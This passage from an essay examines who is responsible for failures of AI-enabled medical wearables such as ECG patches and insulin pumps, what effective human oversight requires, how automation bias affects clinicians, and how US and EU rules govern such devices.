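The sociologist Bruno Latour used a much wider concept of an actor, which covers anything that affects what another agent does. In a 2005 passage that Kropp and Renner quote, he distinguishes intermediaries from mediators. An intermediary passes something on without transforming it, so that "defining its input is enough to define its output", while a mediator changes what it carries. In an ECG patch service, the gateway that forwards the recording looks like an intermediary, and the network that labels the rhythm looks like a mediator. Kropp and Renner think algorithms almost always act as mediators, because they select and weigh information.

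Latour's distinction helps identify influence in mundane features of a device. For example, a transmission limit doesn't change any heartbeat, but it determines which heartbeats a technician will see. The distinction is harder to apply to software. A neural network whose parameters the manufacturer has fixed always gives the same label to the same recording, so it is an intermediary by the quoted definition, even though it reduces thousands of voltages to one word. Classifying a component as an intermediary or a mediator also doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame.

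The anthropologist Lucy Suchman also regards agency as something that arises between people and things, but she pays more attention to people whose work goes unnoticed. Her *Agencies in Technology Design* describes a study of anaesthesia by Dawn Goodwin. Staff, machines and routines together gradually take over the patient's vital functions as he loses consciousness and return them as he wakes. The anaesthetist has to keep this arrangement working by reading signs and making judgements. Suchman writes that "humans disappear and artifacts are mystified" when such work is hidden.

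Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, gives a similar warning about the term "AI". Even critics who argue about the dangers of AI tend to treat it as a single thing that acts. She would prefer critics to examine particular techniques, where people use them and what effects they have. In a passage that Downes quotes on his website, she attributes AI's thing-like character to a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, include "agent" among the terms that carry both a narrow technical meaning and a human-like one at once.

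In the Philips case, the software had apparently recognised the arrhythmias, but nobody reviewed them because a step in the routing was disabled. It would have been natural but misleading to say "The AI missed the arrhythmia". Only a person or an organisation can explain why the step stayed disabled for two years.

### Kropp and Renner's argument

Kropp and Renner draw a different conclusion from the entanglement of people and devices. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

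1. Agency arises in networks. Noah, his therapists and the wristband can each do certain things only because of the others. Kropp and Renner call this "co-agency".
2. No member of such a network understands or controls all of it. The therapists depend on sensor processing that they can hardly influence, for example.
3. Taking responsibility presupposes that someone can assess the consequences of an action and control it accordingly.
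4. Responsibility is therefore distributed over the network. It is "ineffective" to assign it to individual components, or to fix in advance how people, organisations and technology share it.

The claim about networks is true if agency means causal agency. A sensor does nothing until someone puts it on, and the therapist cannot respond to Noah's stress at school without one. But Kropp and Renner try to narrow the difference between human and technical action further by arguing that software follows if-then rules and is "therefore more purposive than most human behavior", while people often act automatically, as Noah does at the sink. But following a rule is not the same as having a purpose. If it were, a thermostat would be more purposive than the person who sets it. Noah's compulsion may well reduce his responsibility for washing his hands, but it does not reduce an engineer's responsibility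 for choosing a threshold after a meeting.

Responsibility rarely requires control of the whole network, which nobody has. A technician at a monitoring service cannot change the algorithm that labels heartbeats, but she can open the recordings in her queue, and her employer can count how many reach it. Kropp and Renner themselves define control as the capacity to influence a situation so that it unfolds as the responsible people intend, and influence comes in degrees.

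The conclusion is that several parties usually share responsibility and that nobody can settle their shares beforehand. The first part follows easily from the premises, but the second does not. Before the first patient puts on a patch, a maker and a clinic can agree that the maker will phone about long pauses and that the clinic will keep someone available to answer. Like any contract, such an agreement will not cover every failure.

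The stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper. Kropp and Renner distinguish accountability, which concerns what someone did, from responsibility, which looks forward to what someone ought to do. Forward-looking responsibility is of little use unless people know about it in advance. They also warn that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility, and the obvious remedy is to tell each of them what they are responsible for. On a milder reading, no general formula can divide responsibility between people and technology, so each network must be examined separately. That is reasonable, and it leaves room for duties agreed in advance.

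### Can a wristband change itself?

Kropp and Renner write that Noah's wristband may adjust its thresholds "unsupervised" as he uses it. Two pages later they write that "technology cannot change itself", and give this as the reason nobody can readily delegate responsibility to AI.

A simple updating rule shows how both statements could be true. Suppose the band gives an impulse when Noah's heart rate variability (RMSSD) falls below a threshold, and recalculates the threshold every night:

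new threshold = 0.9 × old threshold + 0.1 × the day's average

The threshold starts at 30 milliseconds, and Noah then has a bad week, averaging 20 each day. The threshold drops to 29 after one day and to about 24.8 after seven. A reading of 25 would have set off an impulse at the start of the week but no longer does. Nobody chose the figure of 24.8, but someone chose the formula, the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and whether the threshold may fall without limit.

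The band therefore changes its settings but not the rule for changing them. Kropp and Renner's sentence is correct if it means that technology cannot change itself deliberately. They probably intend this, since they contrast technology with people, who can. Taken literally, the sentence contradicts their description of the wristband as transactive, the grade of machine agency at which a device alters its own rules.

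The term "unsupervised" adds to the confusion. In machine learning, it means that a program looks for patterns in data without examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It does not describe how closely engineers monitor the program, and even a supervised method can run unattended for years.

The data science agent in Google's coaching prototype goes further than the wristband by writing new code for each question, so no engineer chose the formula behind a particular answer. People still decided to let it write code and to show the results to users. Kropp and Renner similarly observe that certain actors authorise the introduction of AI, and that none of these actors is an AI. These human decisions are a better reason to keep responsibility with people than the claim that technology cannot change itself.

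### When nobody could have predicted the result

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and responsibility. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it works as the manual describes, but not if it explodes or its brakes fail, because he lacked control over it. Matthias held that neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can in principle predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible or liable. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

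One reply is that responsibility does not require predicting each result. Apple cannot foresee which wearers with high blood pressure its software will fail to notify, but it has measured their share at 58.8%. A company that knows its product's error rate can decide whether to sell it, whom to warn and when to withdraw it. Johnson and Verdicchio similarly reply that, however far a machine's behaviour is from any human decision, people decided to build it and to delegate a goal to it, and they may have been negligent in doing so.

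Matthias's argument is strongest for a device that keeps learning after sale, because the maker tested a version that no longer exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree: the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This version is easier to defend, but it implies that a company could reduce its responsibility by selling something it does not control. The Irish Times (2023) reports that Matthias now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, so he evidently does not think unpredictability excuses them.

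### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, one danger is that no one is held responsible, and another is that the blame falls on someone who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for the second danger in a paper that she first presented in 2016 and published in a journal in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

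One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors in a thunderstorm, and the flight computers returned control to pilots who could not make sense of the situation in time. Elish studied a few accidents and how people explained them afterwards, so her work shows that people can blame the wrong person, but not how often they do.

In *Taming artificial intelligence*, Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) respond to this problem by proposing that the people accountable for a system should also have control over it, and that those who control it should be accountable for it. By their definitions, someone has control if she understands what is happening and can influence it in predictable ways, and she is accountable if she has to explain her conduct to others who can question her, judge her and impose consequences. The two should go together because control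 enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so.

Grote and colleagues then let accountability follow the kind of system:

- If the software is simple and leaves the final decision to its users, the users answer for the outcome and the developers for how the software works.
- If the software is a complex network that the developers have frozen, the developers answer for both.
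- If the network keeps learning, the developers answer for what they can still control, and their senior management answers for the rest.

The last provision closes most of the loophole in the graded version of Matthias's argument, because managers decide whether to release a product that their own engineers cannot control. The theory's propositions are still untested. Grote and colleagues support them with examples and earlier research, such as a finding that accountability causes less stress in people who have more say over their work. They wrote the theory for organisations and want developers, users and managers to negotiate the division among themselves, so a wearer at home would not take part.

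In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose that the law treat AI systems according to their category. They class diagnostic AI among the "confined actors", or advanced tools, and would hold the manufacturer responsible for it under stricter product liability. Systems that form relationships with people, such as companion robots, would get limited rights, including protection against arbitrary deactivation. That protection would be odd for Noah's band if it ever reached this category, because his therapy aims for him to stop needing it. For future systems that set their own long-term goals, Ning and Ding consider qualified legal personhood. They acknowledge the objection that people could then avoid responsibility by shifting legal fault to the machine, which critics call "responsibility laundering".

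### One missed alert, several verdicts

Suppose a man wears a monitored ECG patch with a transmission limit like the one on the Zio AT. The patch reaches its limit on the tenth day. He has a dangerous arrhythmia on the eleventh, and his doctor does not learn of it until a week later. The table compares this case with one in which the patch has no limit, but the trained network that selects events for transmission misses the arrhythmia.

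| Who is responsible according to | The patch had reached its limit | The network overlooked the event |
|---|---|---|
| Kropp and Renner | Maker, service, clinic and others jointly, in shares that depend on this particular network | The same parties, and anyone who shaped the network's training |
| Johnson and Verdicchio | The maker's managers and engineers | The same people, if they were negligent in building or testing the network |
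| Matthias | The maker, which could foresee the failure | Possibly nobody, if the maker could not predict the network's behaviour |
| Grote and colleagues | The maker, and also the doctor if she knew about the limit and could act on it | The maker's developers |
| Ning and Ding | The maker | The maker |

The table omits Elish because she predicts who will be blamed and does not say who should be. In the first case, it might be the doctor, whose report included a small alert that nobody had explained to her. It might even be the wearer, for not pressing the button.

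Most of these writers would hold the maker responsible for the limit, because its engineers set a fixed number and its staff knew about it. Ning and Ding's reasoning for this conclusion is doubtful, since they assume that failures of confined actors come from technical malfunctions, but this device worked as designed.

The verdicts diverge more if the maker explained the limit and offered a replacement patch, but the doctor ignored the letter. Grote and colleagues can then hold her partly accountable, because she had the information and the means to act. Johnson and Verdicchio's triad leaves her out. Kropp and Renner would include her, along with parties that the others overlook. At iRhythm, for instance, some recordings went unread because registrations were incomplete, and the company pointed to Medicare's billing rules. An investigator looking only for a negligent engineer would have missed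 the registration problem and the possible role of the billing rules.

The overlooked event is the harder case. Suppose the maker tested the network properly, found that it detects 98% of such arrhythmias and told every doctor so, but the wearer's arrhythmia is among the 2% it misses. Nobody was negligent, so perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the same is true of any blood test that sometimes misses a disease. Philosophers have since divided Matthias's responsibility gap into several, because having nobody to blame is different from having nobody who must explain what happened or prevent the next case. The maker can still owe the wearer's family an explanation and can still look for a pattern in the missed events.

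### The seven guidelines

Kropp and Renner offer seven guidelines for people who develop and use such devices, but do not claim to settle how to organise responsibility. They give no tests for whether someone has followed the guidelines, so the checks in the table, applied to Noah's band, are only suggestions.

| Guideline | What it demands | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Revisability | The design stays explainable and open to change as needs and values change | Ask for a different threshold and see who can change it, and how soon |
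| Social responsiveness | Developers consider where else a solution may spread and whose interests it serves | None that is clear-cut; the maker could publish planned uses |
| Internal and external coherence | The device suits different situations, and changes in its infrastructure do not weaken privacy or other protected interests | Find out where the data are stored, and whether families hear of a move from a hospital server to a commercial cloud |
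| Multicausality | Developers keep validating the data processing, models and calibration | Feed in contradictory signals, and repeat the validation after each update |
| Unintended consequences | People remain able to decide and act without the device | Compare Noah's coping in weeks with and without the band |
| Precautionary principle | Those involved map interactions and side effects, and match control with accountability | Look for a named person at every handover |
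| Human-centred design | Developers examine which human and technical capacities the network strengthens or restricts | None that is clear-cut; the answer depends on the case |

An outsider could check five of the seven demands at least in part. The one about unintended consequences is perhaps the most original of these in a medical setting. Kropp and Renner compare it to pilots practising landings in a simulator without the autopilot, and they want therapists to be able to assess a patient with and without the sensor data. A clinic could schedule periods without the data at little cost.

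Social responsiveness and human-centred design are much harder to check. Kropp and Renner worry, for example, that each new application slightly shortens the step from a smart wristband to a smart collar for people who deviate from the norm. A developer can discuss this danger in good faith, but no inspector could establish that the discussion was sufficient.

The precautionary principle is the guideline most relevant to missed alerts. Kropp and Renner cite Grote and colleagues' demand that control tasks and accountability should match, which is close to the view that someone should assign duties in advance. A map of duties for the Zio AT service would have had to state what happens after the last permitted transmission and who tells the doctor. A correct map would not have been enough at Philips, where the software skipped a step. Repeated validation would have been more useful there, provided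 it covered the path from the server to the technician's screen as well as the accuracy of the labels.

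## Oversight: what it takes to supervise such a device

Naming a responsible person at every handover helps only if that person can supervise the device. Oversight is a person's or institution's ability to notice, understand, stop and correct what a device does. A supervisor has to know what the device is doing, understand it well enough to recognise a mistake, and have the time, means and authority to respond.

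Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A doctor who understands ECGs cannot help if she doesn't know her patient's patch has stopped transmitting. A technician may see and understand a dangerous pause in the heartbeat but have no authority to phone the wearer.

The condition about time can be written as an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time for the response to work < time until harm

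Suppose an insulin pump's alarm sounds when the wearer's glucose reaches 80 mg/dl, and her glucose is falling by 2 mg/dl a minute. It will reach 54, a dangerously low level, in 13 minutes. If she needs five minutes to wake up and two to understand the alarm, and sugar takes another 12 to work, she will be six minutes too late. An alarm at 100 mg/dl would give her 23 minutes, which is enough. Stopping the pump would not save her, because the insulin already in her body keeps working. To intervene, she needs sugar within reach of the bed. A defibrillator leaves so little time that clinicians have to supervise it in advance, through its settings.

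Formal authority achieves little without the other conditions. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025), an ethnographic study of four hospitals, describes two ways of working with algorithms. In some cases, doctors and software worked out a decision together. One cardiologist's screen marked in red the heart patients she was supposed to call that morning, but she treated the list as a suggestion. In another case, the staff knew they were formally in charge of an algorithm, but they trusted it naively and understood little of how it worked. They had hardly any influence on the outcome, although on paper the arrangement would look like proper human oversight. Ethnography cannot establish how common each pattern is.

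### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its work. She was writing about process plants and aircraft. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators an arbitrary set of tasks that they could not automate, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

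Both duties are hard because she no longer does the work. Skills fade without practice, and someone who has been watching passively does not have the recent history of the process in mind when she suddenly has to act. People are also poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that attention to a display on which little happens declines after about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

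Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, which may be her most relevant point for insulin pumps. If the thin tube under the skin gradually becomes blocked, glucose rises and the software responds with more insulin. The readings stay acceptable for a while, but by the time they become alarming, the software may have reached its dosing limit and the wearer must solve a serious problem immediately. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously.

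She also concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most training. An iLet wearer who has not calculated a dose for three years will have to calculate one when the pump breaks.

Clinicians expect similar effects from more autonomous software. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany about AI systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. The interviewees hoped for less routine administration, but they expected new work checking results and handling exceptions, and they expected to remain responsible for actions they had delegated. They thought meaningful control depends on how the organisation arranges the work. These are volunteers' expectations, mostly about systems they had not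 yet used, but they match what Wiedemann found among people who build their own insulin loops.

### Do people catch the errors?

Several experiments have tested whether clinicians notice when software is wrong. The one closest to an ECG patch dates from 2003, when Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 junior doctors interpret 18 ECGs with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was right, its advice raised the share of findings the doctors identified correctly from 53.1% to 68.1%. When it was wrong, the share fell from 56.7% to 48.3%, though a drop of that size could have been due to chance.

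*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
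| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts followed or were misled by wrong suggestions more than half the time. The comparison does not show how they would have done alone.

Explaining a model's advice may not protect clinicians from its errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the 2.2-point improvement could have been due to chance. Some of the highlighted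 areas had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned clinicians that the advice was unreliable.

Rare errors can be harder to catch than common ones, so the results of these experiments may not be too pessimistic, even though the software was wrong far more often than a good device would be. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in pictures of cluttered luggage. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A technician who reviews heart recordings may face the same difficulty, and a more accurate network would make the errors she is looking for even rarer.

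There is also some evidence of the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

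None of these experiments tested wearers. A wearer usually knows less about the disease than a radiologist does, but she has information of her own. She may feel faint while the screen shows a normal value, or remember that she slept on the sensor. This information helps only if she has a second way of measuring and knows when to use it.

### US rules for devices that act and change

US medical device law treats a device that acts by itself much like any other. The maker must show the FDA that the device is reasonably safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to an existing device, and provide adequate directions for use. The directions should therefore cover the wearer's tasks, but no general rule requires the maker to list the tasks of everyone else involved.

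In 2023 the FDA published guidance on devices with "physiologic closed-loop control". It recommends that makers plan for bad sensor data, provide a safe fallback and consider users who lose track of what the device is doing or rely on it too much. Makers are not required to follow these recommendations.

A narrower rule for insulin pumps is binding. It requires a pump that takes commands from separate dosing software to keep a record of every delivery, command, malfunction, alarm and lost connection, so that people can audit the communication between connected devices. The rule does not explicitly require that the wearer be able to read this record in a form she understands.

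In December 2022, Congress created a legal basis for predetermined change control plans, which cover changes made to a device after sale. Apple has one for its rhythm notification. The FDA had accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law lets the agency require labelling that is updated to reflect the changes, and a notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The FDA's guidance also recommends telling users about updates. This is the closest US rules come to a duty to announce a new model, but much depends on what the agency requires in each case.

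In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, summarises the four legal conditions under which such software is not a medical device. The software must not analyse a medical image or a pattern or signal from the body. It must work with medical information. Its recommendations must be for a healthcare professional, who must be able to review the basis for each one independently.

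The last condition resembles a right to see the reasons for a result, but it belongs to professionals, and makers need to meet it only if they want to avoid regulation as a device. The exemption does not cover a coach that advises the wearer directly. It also does not cover software that analyses continuous glucose readings, because the FDA regards these as a pattern, although it counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information. The revised guidance is more lenient about software that gives a doctor only one recommendation, provided it is clinically appropriate.

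### The Whoop dispute

US makers can also avoid device regulation if their product serves general wellness and poses little risk. A dispute over the fitness company Whoop tested the limits of that category.

In 2025, Whoop introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights for its wristband. After the wearer had calibrated it with an ordinary cuff, it estimated her systolic and diastolic pressure each day from data the band collected during sleep. Whoop sold this as wellness information and had no FDA clearance for it. In July 2025, the FDA argued in a warning letter to the company that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, however the feature is marketed, and that a wrong value could harm someone who relied on it. Whoop replied that the feature was for wellness and kept offering it.

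On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its wellness guidance in a way that largely favours Whoop's view. According to Mondaq, a wearable that estimates a value such as blood pressure may now count as a wellness product if it meets six conditions:

- It is noninvasive.
- It uses no technology that would be risky without specific regulatory controls.
- Its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat a disease.
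- Its maker does not intend it to replace an authorised device.
- It does not prompt or guide a specific clinical action.
- It shows values like those used in medicine only if the maker has validated them, for example through its own tests or published research.

Such a product may still notify the wearer that a professional evaluation may be advisable when a value is outside the normal range.

A wristband can show a blood pressure reading of 142/91 every morning without FDA review, provided its maker has validated the numbers and makes no medical claims. Apple's hypertension feature shows no numbers, but it needed clearance because it looks for signs of a disease. Wearers can read how often Apple's software missed hypertension, because the company published a validation study alongside its clearance, but the wristband's maker does not have to publish its validation.

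The boundary also lets the maker leave the diagnosis to the user. Someone who sees a reading of 142/91 will probably look up what it means and conclude that she has high blood pressure. Whoop's supporters can fairly reply that adults have long bought blood pressure cuffs and interpreted the readings themselves, but those cuffs are medical devices, and their makers have to demonstrate their accuracy to a regulator.

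### Generative AI and the TEMPO pilot

The rules are least settled for generative AI, which produces new text or images. A health coach built on a language model uses this kind of AI. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to regulate devices that use it. The agency stresses on its page about *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

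The FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four grades of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision and acting fully autonomously. These grades resemble the levels of automation described by Parasuraman and colleagues. None of them covers acting under the wearer's supervision, which is how an automated insulin pump works while the wearer is awake.

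Other parts of the paper do consider the wearer. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise a wrong output and may be harmed by relying on it. The FDA also asks whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a message any less directive. It considers that a conversation may begin with information and end by steering the user towards an action, a shift that tests of single answers would miss.

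The FDA is also considering whether to assess generative devices somewhat like medical boards assess doctors. A maker would first test the software's knowledge and safety on standard sets of cases, then confirm its performance with real or realistic patients. According to the paper, as quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device" and not just the underlying language model.

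This is sensible, but many makers rent that model from another company, which may update it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that little information is often available about how such models are trained or structured, which makes it difficult to trace an error to the device itself. The FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to model updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. According to Covington, the agency also suggests a voluntary file in which the model's developer would describe the model to the agency, and which a device maker could refer to with the developer's permission. The regulator would then know which model a coach uses, but the proposal does not give the wearer that information.

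The FDA is letting a few makers offer devices before it has authorised them, on terms set out in its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. The pilot covers digital health devices in general and accompanies a Medicare payment scheme for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic pain and depression. The FDA plans to accept up to about ten US-based makers in each of four clinical areas. It may agree not to enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale, and possibly the rules on informed consent and ethics review. In return, the makers collect data on how the device performs and are expected to apply for authorisation eventually.

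The first participant was Dexcom, a maker of glucose sensors, whose programme combines glucose data with "AI insights" and guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the other three were Cadence, which helps clinicians manage high blood pressure, and the mental health companies SonderMind and Limbic. Limbic's AI voice agent delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, "overseen by a clinician". That could mean the clinician listens to the calls, reads summaries or steps in only after an alarm.

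The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in question. Its public table lists the maker, device, clinical area, intended use and any contraindications, but has no column for who does which task.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with oversight directly. It classes AI in a medical device as "high-risk" if the device needs an independent assessment under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. This covers most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, but not a sleep score sold for wellness. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a pacemaker like the one that left Marie Moe breathless on a staircase would probably fall outside it, even though its wearer could not tell what it was doing.

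Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to supply instructions covering the system's capabilities, accuracy, known risks, arrangements for human oversight, and any changes the maker had planned at the first assessment. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can supervise it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The experiments with radiologists suggest that this awareness is the hardest part to achieve by design.

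These duties leave a gap for wearables. The instructions under Article 13 are for "deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. The instructions are therefore meant for a clinic that hands out a monitoring patch, but not for someone who buys a device and uses it at home.

The Medical Device Regulation partly fills the gap. It requires instructions that a layperson can understand. Where appropriate, a device for laypeople must also let them verify that it will work as intended, and warn them if it has failed to give a valid result. A patch that stopped transmitting without warning would have difficulty meeting that standard. Makers can cover both sets of rules in one assessment and one set of technical documents.

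The high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Devices already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly.

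Chatbot providers have a simpler duty: they must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Someone using a chatbot health coach on a watch would learn that software is answering, but not which model it is or whether anyone reviews its advice.

### What makers have to disclose

The table shows whether each of the main rules requires the maker to state who does which task, which model the device uses, and when either changes.

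| Rule | Who does which task | Which model | When either changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US closed-loop guidance | No binding duty | No binding duty | No binding duty |
| US change control plans | No | The plan describes planned changes to the FDA | Users must hear of it only if the FDA requires this |
| US wellness policy | No | No | No |
| US exemption for decision support | No | A professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | No |
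| TEMPO pilot | No published requirement | The FDA may request a description of the device | Reports go to the FDA |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for medical devices | Partly: arrangements for human oversight, for deployers | Partly: capabilities and limits, not the model's identity | Planned changes, for deployers |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Partly: the wearer's own tasks | No | Only as far as the instructions must remain correct |

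No rule in the table requires a maker to give the wearer all three answers. Under most of these rules, information goes to a regulator or a professional, who may be better able to use it but is not there when the wearer has to act.

### The case for lighter rules

Regulators have reasons not to demand more. Software changes quickly, and a long review before each change could leave patients with an older and worse version. According to its announcement, the FDA designed TEMPO to fit "the rapid and iterative nature of digital health development" and to widen access. A device that helps people with untreated high blood pressure cannot help them until it is authorised. Testing before sale also cannot cover every question someone might ask a coach.

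The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a similar case for industry in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports the two-part view of risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It concedes that rules can be too lax as well as too strict.

The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has offered this exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Patient groups have called for broader oversight of generative AI in mental health, according to MedTech Dive. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

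Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how much the monitoring can detect. One method the FDA mentions is to have clinicians review a sample of outputs. Suppose a coach gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and clinicians review 500 of them:

chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer = 1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of encountering the error, and they would still have to recognise it. They may also never receive the data they need. Technicians reviewed recordings throughout the two years of the Philips fault, but the missing events never reached them. Monitoring can replace some testing before sale only if someone also checks for events that the monitoring misses.

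### Practical remedies

Several changes would make oversight easier without requiring anyone to understand a neural network.

The simplest way to support oversight is to show the device's mode plainly. A pump that has stopped responding to glucose could display "fixed dose, not adjusting" until the sensor signal returns, and a patch that has stopped transmitting could flash. The case for this rests mainly on accidents such as the grounding of the Royal Majesty, where the display showed the mode change in small letters. People learn to ignore frequent alarms, so a device should reserve conspicuous signals for changes the wearer can act on.

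A log that the wearer can read would help her reconstruct what happened. OpenAPS already gives a reason for each dose, and US law requires connected insulin pumps to store most of the necessary data. For each action, the log should record the reading, the result, the software version and whether a person reviewed it. Noah's therapist could then see whether the band's threshold had changed in June, though the log would not reveal a faulty sensor.

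Monitoring services could also test themselves with artificial events. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A monitoring service could send a recording of a known dangerous pause through its system every day and measure how long someone takes to pick up the phone. This would test the software, the routing and the technician together. At Philips, it would probably have exposed the disabled step within days, if the test event took the same route as the real ones.

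A published allocation table is the most direct answer to the problem that Kropp and Renner describe. For an imaginary ECG patch, it might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | When this stops | Last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the heartbeat | Patch | The patch comes loose; a light flashes | Unchanged |
| Choose events to send | Software, version 4 | After 500 events; the light flashes | 3 March |
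| Look at the events | Technician, 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. | At night; events wait until morning | 1 June |
| Phone the doctor | Monitoring service | Registration is incomplete | Unchanged |
| Call an ambulance | Wearer | Never | Unchanged |

A wearer could read this table in a minute and learn that nobody looks at their recordings at night. The maker would have to keep it up to date and get the clinic to agree to it, so the two would discover any task that each had left to the other. No trial has shown that such a table prevents harm, and people often ignore leaflets. An easy test would be to give half the wearers the table and ask all of them a week later what they would do about chest pain at 2 a.m.

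Some designs make people think before they accept a result. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than participants who immediately received the suggestion with an explanation, but they also liked these designs less. A maker that competes on convenience has little reason to add such a step, and a wearer who enters four meals a day might soon switch it off.

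## Trust: relying on a device one cannot see into

No wearer can check every dose a pump gives or every heartbeat a patch records, so she sometimes has to rely on the device without checking. People usually call this trust, but the word covers three things that do not always occur together.

Acceptance is willingness to have a device and keep using it. Reliance is acting as though the device will work as intended, such as going to sleep without an alarm because the pump will reduce the insulin if glucose falls. Trust is an attitude of confidence that makes a person willing to rely on the device. Marie Moe depended on her pacemaker even after she had good reason to distrust its settings, because she could not take it off. A person may also trust a watch completely but not wear it because the strap itches.

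### Trust or only reliance?

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a device. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill. She contrasted this with the way Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. A wearable device has no goodwill, so on this account its wearer can rely on it but not trust it.

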